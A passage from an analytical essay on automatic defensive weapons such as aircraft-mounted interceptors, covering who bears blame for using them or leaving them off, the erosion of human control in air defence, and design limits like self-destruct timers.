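A veto that nobody can use in time might also shift blame onto the wrong person. If the interceptor hit the wingman, investigators could blame the pilot for not cancelling the launch. Kleczkowska places more weight on the earlier decisions to program and activate a weapon, and doubts that people can do much to correct those decisions once the weapon is operating. On that view, an investigation should start with the people who chose the two-second delay.

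### Blame for leaving it off

Commanders and designers can also be responsible for failing to provide a defence. In Devitt's summary, people are morally responsible for a decision if they were free and able to make it, had the relevant knowledge and could reasonably foresee the consequences. A commander who disconnects automatic flares for no good reason could meet all these conditions.

Armed forces do hold commanders responsible for leaving automatic defences inactive. After the attack on USS Stark, whose Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby, the US Navy removed the captain from command and reprimanded him, though for a wider failure to prepare the ship's defences.

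A decision to withhold an automatic defence should be judged by what people knew at the time and what they could expect over many flights. A commander who forbids automatic interceptors on quiet patrols may be right even if an interceptor would have saved a pilot who is later killed by a missile. Designers can likewise justify holding back an interceptor that confuses aircraft with missiles in tests, though their case is weaker if they never measured how often it did so.

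Some philosophers hold that killing is worse than letting someone die, which would favour leaving the interceptor off in doubtful cases. This is a weaker defence for a commander than for a bystander, because the commander sent the pilot into danger and owes the pilot reasonable protection.

Officials may still find it safer to withhold an automatic defence, because most people will blame the enemy if an undefended pilot dies, whereas the air force is plainly responsible if an interceptor it installed kills a wingman. The long wait for Auto GCAS shows how much harm a delay can do, though both caution and a lack of money contributed to that wait.

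### From defence to attack

Critics worry that accepting automatic defence will make it harder for people to take back control and easier for them to accept automatic attack. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) presents a study by Bode and Tom Watts of 28 air defence systems and of failures such as Iran's shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. They argue that decades of using such systems have gradually reduced human control over particular uses of force. An essay in E-International Relations also argues that practices which compromise human control can become accepted, but it draws on Bode's earlier work and so is not independent support. The study is evidence that control can erode within air defence, but not that defensive weapons lead to offensive ones.

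The ICRC sees a trend towards "offensive" autonomous weapons, such as loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Loitering munitions are not modified missile defences, so their spread shows that automatic attack is growing alongside automatic defence, but not whether one caused the other.

The 2023 US directive widened the exemption for defensive weapons, though it still covers only defence. Breaking Defense interprets the directive's rule on networked weapons as letting one fire even if the link to its supervisor has failed, which comes close to letting it act for a silent pilot.

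There is also evidence that people can take back control. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Land mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons, are a larger example. Governments restricted them in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996 and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Reaching that point took years and many casualties, and some military powers still refuse to give up the weapons. The ICRC concludes that bans work best before a weapon is in wide use, which is a reason to settle the limits on return fire before fighters carry interceptors.

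Engineers can also build some limits into the weapon itself. If an interceptor destroyed itself three seconds after launch, it would travel about 1.8 km at the assumed speed of 600 m/s. That is far enough for a last-moment interception but not to reach a launcher 20 km away. The timer could also serve as the self-destruct mechanism that the ICRC wants when nobody can intervene. An air force could remove the limit, but it would have to modify the interceptors, which is harder to do unnoticed than adding an entry to a list of permitted targets.
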